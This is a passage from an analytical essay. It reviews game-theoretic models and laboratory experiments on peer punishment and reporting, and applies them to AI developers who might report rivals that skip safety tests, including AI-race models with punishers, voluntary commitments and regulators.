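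Real metanorms exist. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, presented hypothetical cases to the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to make men take part in dangerous raids and battles. Participants wanted to punish people who failed to sanction an offender, as well as people who sanctioned irresponsibly. Their feelings about hypothetical cases may differ from what they would sacrifice to act on real ones, but the evidence suggests that a metanorm can discourage reckless enforcement as well as silence.

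Boyd and Richerson identified a more basic weakness, which is that punishment can sustain any rule, or "anything else", as their title puts it. Suppose that everyone in the four-player example takes 12 units from anyone who breaks a rule, and 12 from anyone who doesn't help punish. A player who breaks the rule then loses 36. A player who refuses to punish saves 4 but loses at least 24. The calculation is the same whether the rule is to test every model or never to tell a regulator about a rival, because it doesn't include the rule's value to the group.

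### Copying the majority

Punishers can also persist in models that assume people copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, show that even a very weak tendency to copy common behaviour can be enough to keep punishers in the population.

Their argument starts from the rarity of punishment in a group where nearly everyone contributes. Punishers then earn only slightly less than others, so a slight preference for doing what most people do can make up the difference. Let e be the probability that someone who means to contribute or punish fails to do so by mistake. The weight that people must give to copying the majority, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly

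e × (cost of punishing ÷ loss imposed).

If people make mistakes 5% of the time and punishers lose a third as much as the people they punish, the required weight on conformity is about 1.7%. Without punishment, people would contribute only if that weight were above 50%, and a society that conformist would hardly ever adopt anything new.

The required weight falls further if people also punish those who fail to punish, because they need to do so only after two mistakes in a row. Each additional level of punishment multiplies the weight by the group's size times e. In a group of five, the second level needs a weight of about 0.4%. However weak conformity is, it can sustain punishment at some level. Punishment at that level makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to contributing. This works only if e, the rate of mistakes, is below one divided by the group's size, so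 extra levels don't help a group of five whose members fail more than a fifth of the time.

Conformity also preserves a state in which nobody contributes or punishes, as Henrich and Boyd recognise. They use competition between groups to explain why contributing and punishing spread, since people may imitate members of neighbouring groups who are visibly better off. The leading AI developers are more like one group than many, so they may have no better-off group to copy. Companies do imitate each other's compliance practices, but that helps only once reporting is normal.

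### Reputation and exclusion

Some punishments save the punisher resources. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, people first decide whether to contribute to a group project, and anyone who doesn't is in bad standing for life. In each of many later periods, one randomly chosen member needs help, which the others can give. A type called a Shunner contributes and helps members in good standing, but refuses to help those in bad standing.

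Refusing to help doesn't reduce a Shunner's payoff, whereas helping would. A cooperator who helps everyone earns less than a Shunner because it wastes resources on members in bad standing. Mistakes therefore favour Shunners, although they put ordinary punishers at a disadvantage, because they create more members to refuse. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and there are 20 periods on average. Access to that help is worth about 18 over a lifetime, so members have ample reason to contribute.

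In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out people who contribute to the project and then accept help without giving any. In Fowler's simplified version, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply. In their original model, someone who refuses to help a deserving member loses good standing until they next help somebody, so Fowler's objection is probably strongest where groups keep poor track of who helped whom.

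Panchanathan and Boyd concede other limits. Everybody has to know everybody else's history, and they did not analyse what happens when people disagree about who misbehaved. Shunning can support harmful norms, because its stability does not depend on how large the project's benefit is. Shunners also can't get started in a population whose members already help each other regardless of who contributed to the project. The majority sees the Shunners' refusal to help as bad behaviour, so the Shunners lose the help that everyone else receives.

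Among AI developers, shunning might mean excluding A from an arrangement for sharing information about incidents. B would lose little beyond what it would have learnt from A. But if A then misses a warning about a dangerous flaw, everyone's risk goes up. Panchanathan and Boyd note that this kind of punishment harms the group, and the harm might be large when the group withholds safety information. Someone also has to find out who deserves shunning, and a developer that leaves this to others free-rides on their work.

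Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, find that excluding free-riders from the shared benefit can overcome second-order free-riding, even when exclusion is costly and sometimes fails. In the worked example, A still receives 24 units from the pot when it withholds. If B can spend 4 units to exclude A, and B, C and D divide A's 24 units, B ends the same round with 28 units instead of 24. B therefore has an immediate reason to act, although C and D gain more and end with 32.

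Exclusion requires a benefit that the group can withhold from some members, and withholding it must leave more for the others. A lower risk of catastrophe meets neither condition because it is non-excludable and non-rival. Exclusion is better suited to narrower benefits that developers provide to one another, such as access to joint testing facilities.

### Acting together, or staying out

Punishing is less risky for each punisher, and more likely to succeed, when several people do it together. Dienekes (2010), in *co ordinated punishment and evolution*, compares a lone citizen who goes after a gang, and will probably be killed, with a sheriff who gathers a posse.

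The comparison illustrates a model that Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published in the same year. Players first give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough of them signal, they punish together and share the burden. If too few do, they don't punish, and each signaller loses only what they gave up to signal. This removes much of the disadvantage of being one of the first punishers in a population.

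Some players may signal that they will punish and then leave the punishing to others. According to *Strong reciprocity*, a set of lecture notes on the model, these liars can spread if signalling barely reduces their payoff, so a credible signal has to reduce it substantially. Another type of player never signals or punishes, but contributes whenever there are enough punishers. These players replace the outright non-punishers and settle into a stable mixture with the punishers. Second-order free-riders survive in the model, but they no longer destroy cooperation.

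Roberts objects that if everyone can agree to punish, everyone could agree to cooperate, making punishment unnecessary. This seems to overlook that the model needs only a minimum number of willing punishers, and A need not be among them. B and C could combine their evidence and go to the regulator together, which would split the legal fees and make it harder for A to single out either one. They would first have to find out that they both know, and each would take a risk by raising it.

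Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed in 2007 that letting people opt out could help punishers. In their model, a player can stay out of the public goods game and receive a small, fixed income instead. When defectors are common, the game returns little, so staying out earns more and most players leave. The few who remain play in small groups, where contributors get back a larger share of each unit they put in, and cooperation can begin again. Each restart gives punishers another chance to become common, and in finite populations they then last for long periods. When everyone has to take part, defectors usually take over.

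Roberts considers the assumptions behind this escape restrictive, and the main one doesn't hold for AI safety, because a company that stops building frontier models is still exposed to the danger from A's models.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* observes that the known solutions generally work in environments where something else already favours cooperation, such as reputation, voluntary participation or repeated contact with the same neighbours. Punishment then strengthens that cooperation.

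### From punishing to reporting

A report can cost much less than a punishment with the same effect because an authority imposes the penalty, but the result depends on how often the authority acts. Suppose B pays 1 unit to report A, and one report in four leads to a fine of 12 units. On average, B's 1 unit removes 3 from A, the same ratio as in the worked example. If the authority always acts, the ratio is 12 to 1, and if it never acts, B loses a unit for nothing. A also takes these odds into account. Even if A is certain to be reported, a fine that follows one report in four must be at least 48 units to cancel a gain of 12.

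Timing may favour reporting over punishment. Punishment in the game comes after the contributions, so it can only influence later rounds. A report that reaches the regulator before A releases its model can make A run the test in the current round. B then recovers its 8 units immediately, so reporting can be worthwhile even if B and A have few rounds left together. If the regulator acts with probability r, B gains on average from reporting within the same round when 8r is greater than the cost of reporting. This requires r to exceed one in eight if the cost is 1 unit, and one half if it is 4.

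C still does better than B by staying silent, but when B loses little by reporting, the difference is small and a weaker motive can overcome it. In Henrich and Boyd's formula, reporting needs a conformist weight of about 0.4% if the reporter loses a twelfth as much as the party reported, compared with 1.7% for punishment in which the punisher loses a third as much as the party punished. A modest sense of duty could have the same effect.

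The gradual loss of enforcers may be worse with reporting than with punishment. A punisher in the models uses resources only when it meets a defector, because it detects every offence without effort. B also uses resources on comparisons that find nothing, so when there are no offenders, a willing reporter does worse than everyone else, while a willing punisher does equally well. For example, a company looking for savings might well close a team that has found nothing for three years.

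Galan and Izquierdo's problem of the unseen witness also applies to reporting, and confidentiality complicates it. A confidential report protects B from retaliation, but other developers then can't tell that B reported and C didn't, so they can't reward B with a better reputation or punish C for its silence. Publishing B's name would let them do both but would expose B to retaliation from A.

Reporting to a single authority largely removes two problems with peer punishment. The first is excessive punishment. When B, C and D each punish A without consulting one another, A loses 36 units for a gain of 12, whereas three reports of the same skipped test should lead to one fine. The second is that peers may wait for one another to punish, while a single authority has no other enforcers to wait for. *Solitary punishers constrain free-riding* notes that a group with one designated punisher avoids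 both excessive punishment and the second-order free-rider problem. A regulator can be the designated punisher, but it can't take over the reporting.

Reporting to an authority also limits which norms can be enforced, because a regulator with a written mandate will act only on certain offences, while a developer can punish another for anything it dislikes. Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can stabilise any norm applies more to how developers treat reporters. If they stop sharing information with any company that goes to the regulator, and with any company that still deals with the reporter, they are using peer punishment to enforce silence. The models imply that a norm of silence can be as stable as a norm of reporting.

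## What experiments with people show about peer punishment

In the models, a self-interested player never pays to punish a stranger they won't meet again. Experimenters have tested this since the 1990s by having people play public goods games for real money. People punish far more than they would if they were purely self-interested, but their groups do not always end up better off.

### Punishing strangers

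The standard design comes from *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000). It uses the same payoffs as the four-developer example, with 20 tokens for each player. The 112 participants, all students in Zurich, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign points to one another. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more.

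Forty students stayed in the same group throughout, and the other 72 moved to a new random group every round. Self-interested players would contribute nothing in any of these conditions. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
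| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players received more punishment the further their contribution fell below the group's average. In the fixed groups, 89% of the sanctions against players who had kept some of their tokens led to a larger contribution in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Punishment reduced total earnings at first, because players punished most in the early rounds. The fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, and about 20% more in the last round. The reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

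Fehr and Gächter published a stricter test in 2002, in which 240 students changed groups so that no two met more than once. Any improvement in an offender's behaviour could then benefit only people other than the punisher. Still, 84% of the students punished at least once in six rounds, and 34% did so more than five times. Second-order free-riding is evidently less common among students than in the models. But these experiments made punishing easy because players saw every contribution and never learnt who had punished them.

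### Punishing the wrong people

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Students in every city punished free-riders. In some cities, they were just as harsh on people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh.

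Average contributions with punishment available ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though in some of them the increase was only weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment, because students who were punished in one round did more of it in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who contributed a lot. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions work better alongside trusted courts and police than as a substitute for them.

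The correlation between antisocial punishment and low cooperation does not show which causes the other. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes an experiment that varied how many players cooperated. Antisocial punishment was more common when cooperation was high. Low cooperation therefore probably does not cause antisocial punishment, though antisocial punishment may well cause low cooperation.

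### Retaliation

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. In it, players learnt who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. The study had 84 participants, including 24 in control sessions without retaliation.

When players changed groups every round, they retaliated against about a quarter of the 136 sanctions. More than half of these retaliations were as severe as the original sanction, and 13% were more severe. In the three sessions that allowed retaliation, contributions averaged 3.6 tokens without punishment and about 5 with punishment and retaliation, although they fell in one session. In the control session, where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 tokens to 10.4.

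The threat of retaliation caused much of the harm by discouraging people from punishing at all. According to *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), the journal version of the study, cooperation broke down and groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, analysed messages between participants to identify their motives. Negative emotions provoked by low contributions led people to punish, and those provoked by being punished led them to retaliate.

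### Do punishers and their groups gain?

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) studied pairs instead of groups. Its 104 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In some sessions they could also pay to punish each other. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The people who earned most seldom punished, and tended to respond to a defection by defecting themselves.

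Withholding cooperation works well in pairs because it affects only the defector, but in a group, a player who stops contributing harms everyone. For example, it would be senseless for B to skip its own tests because A skipped one.

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton replied in the same year that most experiments were too short for punishment to pay off. They compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the 50-round games, groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not, because contributions stayed high and the threat of punishment alone was usually enough to keep them high.

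But their players could not take revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran a 30-round experiment with few restrictions on who could punish whom, or when. Punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate, but when they could, groups with punishment did no better over time than groups without it.

The largest study helps to reconcile these results. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They compared pairs of games that were identical except that only one allowed punishment.

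Earnings are given on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the first wave of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave repeated each of 20 new pairs of conditions 8 to 12 times. The average loss was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and of borderline statistical significance. The effect varied widely in this second wave, where punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

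Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, and this effect was smaller if they could also see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who talk can agree on what deserves punishment and avoid punishing the same person too much.

The ratio between the cost of a punishment and the loss it imposed hardly improved the predictions, although models of peer punishment depend heavily on it. Alsobay and colleagues caution that this may reflect a flaw in their statistical model. That model still predicted the second wave better than any of the 553 people who tried, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the rest.

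People may also choose to live under sanctions. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2006 experiment in which players could move between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. The original had 84 participants and the replication had 1,008, in seven European laboratories. In five laboratories the result met every criterion for a successful replication. Most players joined the group with sanctions, and they contributed and earned more there. The other two laboratories found weaker effects in the same direction.

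In all these games, the players themselves benefit from cooperating, whereas much of the benefit of AI safety goes to outsiders. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, had successive groups decide whether to pay for something that would benefit only later groups. Without punishment, groups seldom raised enough. Letting members of the same group punish one another was partly successful, so people will sometimes enforce a rule for the benefit of others.

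### Uninvolved observers

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied whether people punish an offence that has not harmed them. In their first experiment, published in 2004, one player had 100 points and could give up to half to a second player, who had none. A third player observed and had 50 points to spend on punishment, with each point spent removing three from the first player. About 60% of the 22 observers punished any gift below half. Players who gave nothing lost 42 points on average, but the 58 they kept was still more than the 50 they would have had after an equal split.

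They then compared observers with victims in a prisoner's dilemma with 94 participants. A victim spent 8.4 points on average to punish a defector, which reduced the defector's score by about 25. An observer spent 3.1 points to punish someone who had defected against a cooperator, which removed about 9. Defecting gained a player 10 points, so a defector still came out ahead when only one observer could punish, but not when the victim could.

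If two observers had each spent as much, defection would have been unprofitable, but each might have left the punishing to the other. B is between a victim and an observer, because A's skipped test exposes B to some danger and costs it some sales. An evaluator with no competing product is closer to an observer, so it might be less motivated to act.

Paying people to punish others can reduce cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports four experiments in which one player decided how to split $20 and a third party could punish that player. The 3,099 people who decided on the split were less likely to share the money equally when the third party earned money by punishing. People seem to read paid punishment as a sign of greed rather than disapproval. The effect was smaller when the rules prevented the third party from punishing those who had shared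 fairly. People may similarly distrust a developer that reports a rival and profits from the rival's delay, even if the report is accurate.

### Do people support those who punish?

Axelrod's metanorm requires people to punish those who fail to punish. Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay tested this in 2008 in three experiments, where participants played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish one another for how they had treated others. The participants supported people who had rewarded cooperators, and some punished those who had not. But they did not reward people for punishing free-riders or punish people for failing to do so, and they did not approve of punishers more than of non-punishers.

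This result counts against any scheme that relies on B's peers to condemn C for its silence, and it conflicts with what the Turkana said about hypothetical cases. The Turkana were judging conduct in war under a norm they all knew, whereas Kiyonari and Barclay's participants had no shared rule that anyone ought to punish. The results suggest that thanking reporters may be easier to establish than blaming those who stay silent, although participants in these experiments would thank only people who had rewarded others.

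How people judge a punisher also depends on whether the punisher belongs to the group. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively irrespective of non-cooperators' motivation* (Li and Mifune, 2023) notes that earlier studies found favourable opinions of uninvolved third parties who punish, but unfavourable opinions of group members who punish one another. Li and Mifune suspected that this disapproval came from sympathy for free-riders who were only afraid of being exploited, but people still disapproved of punishment within the group when the free-rider was greedy. An outside evaluator may therefore get more credit than a rival for making the same report.

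### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepted the laboratory results but argued in 2012 that they do not explain cooperation in everyday life. Ethnographic accounts of small societies contain few cases of individuals punishing an offender at great personal sacrifice. People mostly gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice. When they use harsher penalties, they tend to act together, with the group's approval, so that nobody bears the burden or faces revenge alone.

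One reply is that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups punished less as contributions rose, so someone who saw only the last round might have thought punishment was unimportant. Another reply is that some societies do punish severely. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd documented beatings and fines for Turkana men who deserted during raids. But the deserter's peers decide on these penalties together, which fits Guala's account fairly well.

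Field experiments partly support both sides. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had people litter and block the escalators at a busy Athens metro station. Some passers-by rebuked them, but most did nothing.

Guala's objection applies less to reporting than to punishment, since a report passes on information, as gossip does. But gossip may not sustain cooperation for long unless punishment can follow. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), groups of four played for 40 rounds, longer than in almost all earlier experiments, to give players time to learn that disapproval could not hurt them. Disapproval sustained cooperation less well than punishment that cost money. If the same holds for developers, a report that leads only to embarrassment will lose its effect over time.

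### From students to developers

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned about $32 for a two-hour session, so none of them could spend much on punishment. These experiments show that most people will give up a little money to act on their anger. They provide almost no evidence about whether a company would spend millions on punishment, or about how people would respond to an offence that could kill people.

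Repeated contact carries over best, because developers resemble the fixed groups in which punishment worked well. But punishers in those groups were anonymous, whereas A could probably guess which of four rivals had reported it. Nikiforakis's game is therefore a closer match than Fehr and Gächter's. A confidential reporting channel would help, but less if only one rival could have found the fault.

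Developers may also lack free communication, the condition that mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments. Players who could chat were free to agree on whom to punish, but competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on. Companies listed on a stock exchange also publish their earnings, and in the experiments visible earnings weakened the benefit of a long game.

The managers and lawyers who decide for a company are probably less angry than students who have just lost money, which could prevent some reports and some pointless revenge. But managers who approve a report are spending the company's money rather than their own, which could make them more willing to act than a student with 20 tokens. Experiments on individuals cannot show which effect is larger.

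Almost all of these experiments also gave players free, accurate information about one another's conduct, so developers would probably report unsafe behaviour less often than the high rates of punishment in the laboratory suggest.

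## Models of an AI race in which developers sanction each other

Developers in an AI race can be ahead of or behind one another, unlike players in a public goods game. A developer that skips a test gains time on its rivals, and a report that delays the developer's release takes that time away. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, and later papers add punishment, regulators and media.

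### How the race works

Two developers race towards a breakthrough that takes W steps. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and completes one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers share market revenue b in every round, in proportion to their speed. The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, which the two split if they finish together.

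A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, or half that if it is unsafe half the time. In each round, there is also a probability f that its unsafe work is discovered, in which case it loses that round's revenue. The table gives a developer's payoff in one round, excluding the prize and the risk of disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
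|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | f × b + (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − f) × s × b/(s + 1) | (1 − f²) × b/2 |

Han and colleagues usually set s to 1.5, c to 1, b to 4, W to 100 and B to 10,000. If f is zero, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. The prize is worth far more than these earnings. Two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each of them 50 a round. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 a round if it wins alone and 75 if it shares the prize with another unsafe developer.

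If the risk of disaster is 65%, two safe developers earn 51 a round each and two unsafe ones earn 27 on average, so both are better off if both are safe. But an unsafe developer earns 53 against a safe rival, which earns 0.6, so each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does.

The developers in the model don't work this out. A population of 100 meet in pairs, tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally try something at random. Roughly speaking, a strategy takes over if it earns more when half the population uses it. If the prize is large enough to ignore market revenue, everyone being safe pays more than everyone being unsafe when

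p > 1 − 1/s,

and safe development spreads when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster | Pays developers more if all do it | Spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle region is a dilemma, and the dilemma is milder in the upper part of that region. Above about 67%, a lone unsafe developer earns less than the safe developers, so safe development could last if everyone had already adopted it. With five developers, the dilemma extends from 33% to 94%, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from the others.

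Neither copying a rival's last move nor the risk of discovery does much to prevent unsafe work in this race. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. Discovery costs a developer only 2.4 in revenue, while the prize is worth 150 a round. Han and colleagues found that discovery didn't deter unsafe work even when the developer also lost its revenue in later rounds. A report that only makes A lose some customers would therefore not deter it, but one that delays its release might. If the breakthrough is very far off, revenue matters more than the prize, and the chance of discovery becomes the main deterrent.

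### Slowing a rival down

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race that includes a developer who punishes unsafe rivals. This developer always works safely. After a rival has acted unsafely, it slows the rival down and loses some of its own speed in doing so. The paper's examples of such punishment include reporting misconduct to authorities and the media, and refusing to collaborate.

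If the punisher takes one step per round from both itself and the unsafe developer, the unsafe developer slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, and the punisher stops. The unsafe developer still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth only about 50 per round. The table gives average earnings per round when the risk of disaster is 65%.

| | Against a safe developer | Against a punisher | Against an unsafe developer |
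|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer that never punishes | 51 | 51 | 0.6 |
| Punisher | 51 | 51 | −1 |
| Unsafe developer | 53 | 19 | 27 |

If half the population is unsafe and the other half is safe but never punishes, unsafe developers get an average payoff of 40 and safe ones get 26. If the safe half are all punishers, unsafe developers average 23 and punishers 25, so punishers spread.

Let r be the number of rounds that the unsafe developer needs after its rival slows it down. If the prize is large, punishers spread when

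p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

| Speed taken from each developer | Rounds the unsafe developer needs | Risk above which punishers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 72% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.5 | It never finishes | 33% |

The strongest punishment removes the whole dilemma, even though the punisher gives up as much speed as it takes away. One-to-one punishment usually fails in an ordinary public goods game because the punisher loses as much as the offender. Here, the same loss of speed reduces the unsafe developer's earnings more than 20 times as much as the punisher's. The unsafe developer's earnings fall from 53 to 19, while the punisher, which was going to lose the race anyway, drops only from 0.6 to −1 by stopping. Even if neither developer ever finishes that race, punishers do well overall because they share the prize whenever they race against other safe developers.

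Punishment reduces unsafe work most when it slows the punisher only slightly and its rival a lot. For B, that would mean a report that occupies a few engineers for a week but delays A's release by months.

The second-order free-riders in this model are safe developers that never punish, which earn 1.6 more than punishers against each unsafe rival. As in the public goods game, non-punishers can replace punishers by chance once no unsafe developers are left. Unsafe developers can then replace non-punishers, and punishers can replace unsafe developers, so the population may cycle.

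The calculation favours punishers in one respect. Han and colleagues assume that developers try new strategies so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Punishers, non-punishers and unsafe developers therefore never compete together, so non-punishers never gain an advantage over punishers while the punishers are sanctioning unsafe developers.

A safe developer can also reward a safe rival by giving up some of its own speed to increase the rival's. Developers who give this help always earn less than safe developers who accept it and give none, so they stay rare. They can still improve safety by displacing unsafe developers before other safe developers displace them. This works only if the rival gains more speed than the helper gives up. For example, if a developer gives up 1.5 steps to give its rival 3, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Punishment usually reduces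 unsafe work at least as much as reward does, and when developers can use both, the results are close to those of punishment alone.

### Over-regulation and voluntary commitments

Punishment can also lead to what Han and colleagues call over-regulation, in which punishers spread even though the developers would all earn more by taking the risk of disaster. When that risk is 20%, two unsafe developers earn 62 a round each and two safe ones earn 51. But if a punisher can give up only 0.3 steps a round to slow its unsafe rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 steps a round and the rival at 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, so punishers can spread.

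Whether this is a real loss depends on whom a disaster harms. The calculation counts only developers' earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out the safe rival's earnings, but this made little difference in a short race, because the safe rival has almost nothing to lose. Neither version includes harm to the public. If a disaster harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, the risk above which everyone should develop safely would fall from 33% to 17%, and if it harmed them ten times as much, to 3%. For a test that guards against biological weapons, the range of risks in which enforcement does more harm than good may be very small.

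Regulators often don't know in advance how risky a new technology is, so they can't easily limit punishment to the cases where it helps. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers who break a promise to work safely. In its model, which has five strategies, two developers choose before each race whether to make that promise, and the agreement stands only if both accept.

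| Strategy | Offers to commit | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Is safe under an agreement and punishes a partner that breaks it |
| Second-order free-rider | Yes | Is safe under an agreement but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Is unsafe anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Is unsafe |
| Independent | No | Is safe |

At low risk, open risk-takers dominate because nobody punishes them. Punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma region, and independents dominate at higher risk. Compared with punishment alone, commitments therefore avoid over-regulation and reduce unsafe work in much of the dilemma region. Some cheats survive when punishers lose a lot relative to the effect of the punishment. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing, which removes second-order free-riding among the developers, but the model doesn't cover who funds the institution.

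Commitments succeed in the dilemma region partly because punishers act unsafely towards anyone who won't commit, so a risk-taker gains nothing by refusing. It would be alarming if real developers made the same threat. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes when committed players stay safe without an agreement, although their explanation of the main result relies on the threat.

In the example of the five developers, A is a cheat because it promised to run the weapons test and did not. B would only have to show that A broke its promise, which is easier than showing that A's model is dangerous. But a developer that never promised anything would escape punishment, however much danger it created for the public.

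### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that punishers notice all unsafe work at no cost. Suppose instead that they notice it in only some races. With a 65% risk of disaster and a punishment that takes one step from each developer, punishers spread only if they catch about 88% of unsafe rivals. If the punishment takes 1.5 steps from each, they need to catch 55%, which is still more than half. Harsher punishment can therefore make up for poorer detection, but only in part.

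The model has no regulator that decides whether to act on a report. With one, the 88% threshold would apply to the chance that B notices the skipped test multiplied by the chance that the regulator acts in time. If B notices nine times in ten, the regulator would have to act in time on almost every report.

Punishers also never accuse a safe rival, although Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might slow a competitor for selfish reasons. In their model this would be profitable, and most profitable with the sanctions that best deter unsafe work. A developer that gives up 0.3 steps each round to take 1 from a safe rival would stop that rival and win the whole prize in about 143 rounds. It would earn about 70 a round, compared with 50 for an honest tie.

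The assumption that developers meet in pairs may matter most. In a race between two, a punisher has little to lose because the unsafe developer would otherwise win. Suppose instead that all five developers are racing, A is unsafe, and B sanctions A in a way that slows them both by one step a round. C, D and E then finish first and share the prize. B gets nothing, as it would have if it had kept quiet, and has also slowed itself down. Even a slight delay would put B behind the three that stayed silent. The race therefore worsens second-order free-riding when there are bystanders, unless they share the burden or reporting doesn't slow B at all.

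If late finishers still earned a reasonable share, a week's delay would cost B a little revenue instead of the whole prize. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races even though several advanced AI systems may coexist.

It is also doubtful that imitation describes how a handful of companies would behave in a race they may run only once. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race on 338 people, who played in pairs for nine rounds on average. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%. People often chose unsafe work even at 90%, about as often as at 60%. They were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe, and tended to take more risks when behind. Fernández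 Domingos and Han had not planned these last comparisons, and the experiment did not include punishment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game with AI language models and reports that their strategies are more extreme than people's.

If people react to a rival's unsafe work by copying it, an early report could stop the behaviour from spreading. But people who fall behind take more risks, so slowing down an unsafe developer might also make it more reckless. In the race model, an unsafe developer that loses speed never becomes safer or more reckless.

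A public warning can also speed up other developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger it has found in its own work. Outsiders can then protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and accelerate. Over a wide range of conditions, doubling the laboratory's return from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so the overall chance of acceleration quadruples. The paper concerns self-reports, but B's report on A could have a similar effect if it showed C, D and E how capable A's model is.

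### Adding regulators, media and users

Several extensions replace the punisher with someone whose job is to enforce the rules or inform the public. They also drop the race and have developers choose between safe and unsafe products, which users can adopt or refuse.

Regulators may also fail to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that receives funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not it enforces them. Since enforcement costs money, regulators in this model always do better by neglecting it, and harsher penalties for developers make no difference if nobody imposes them.

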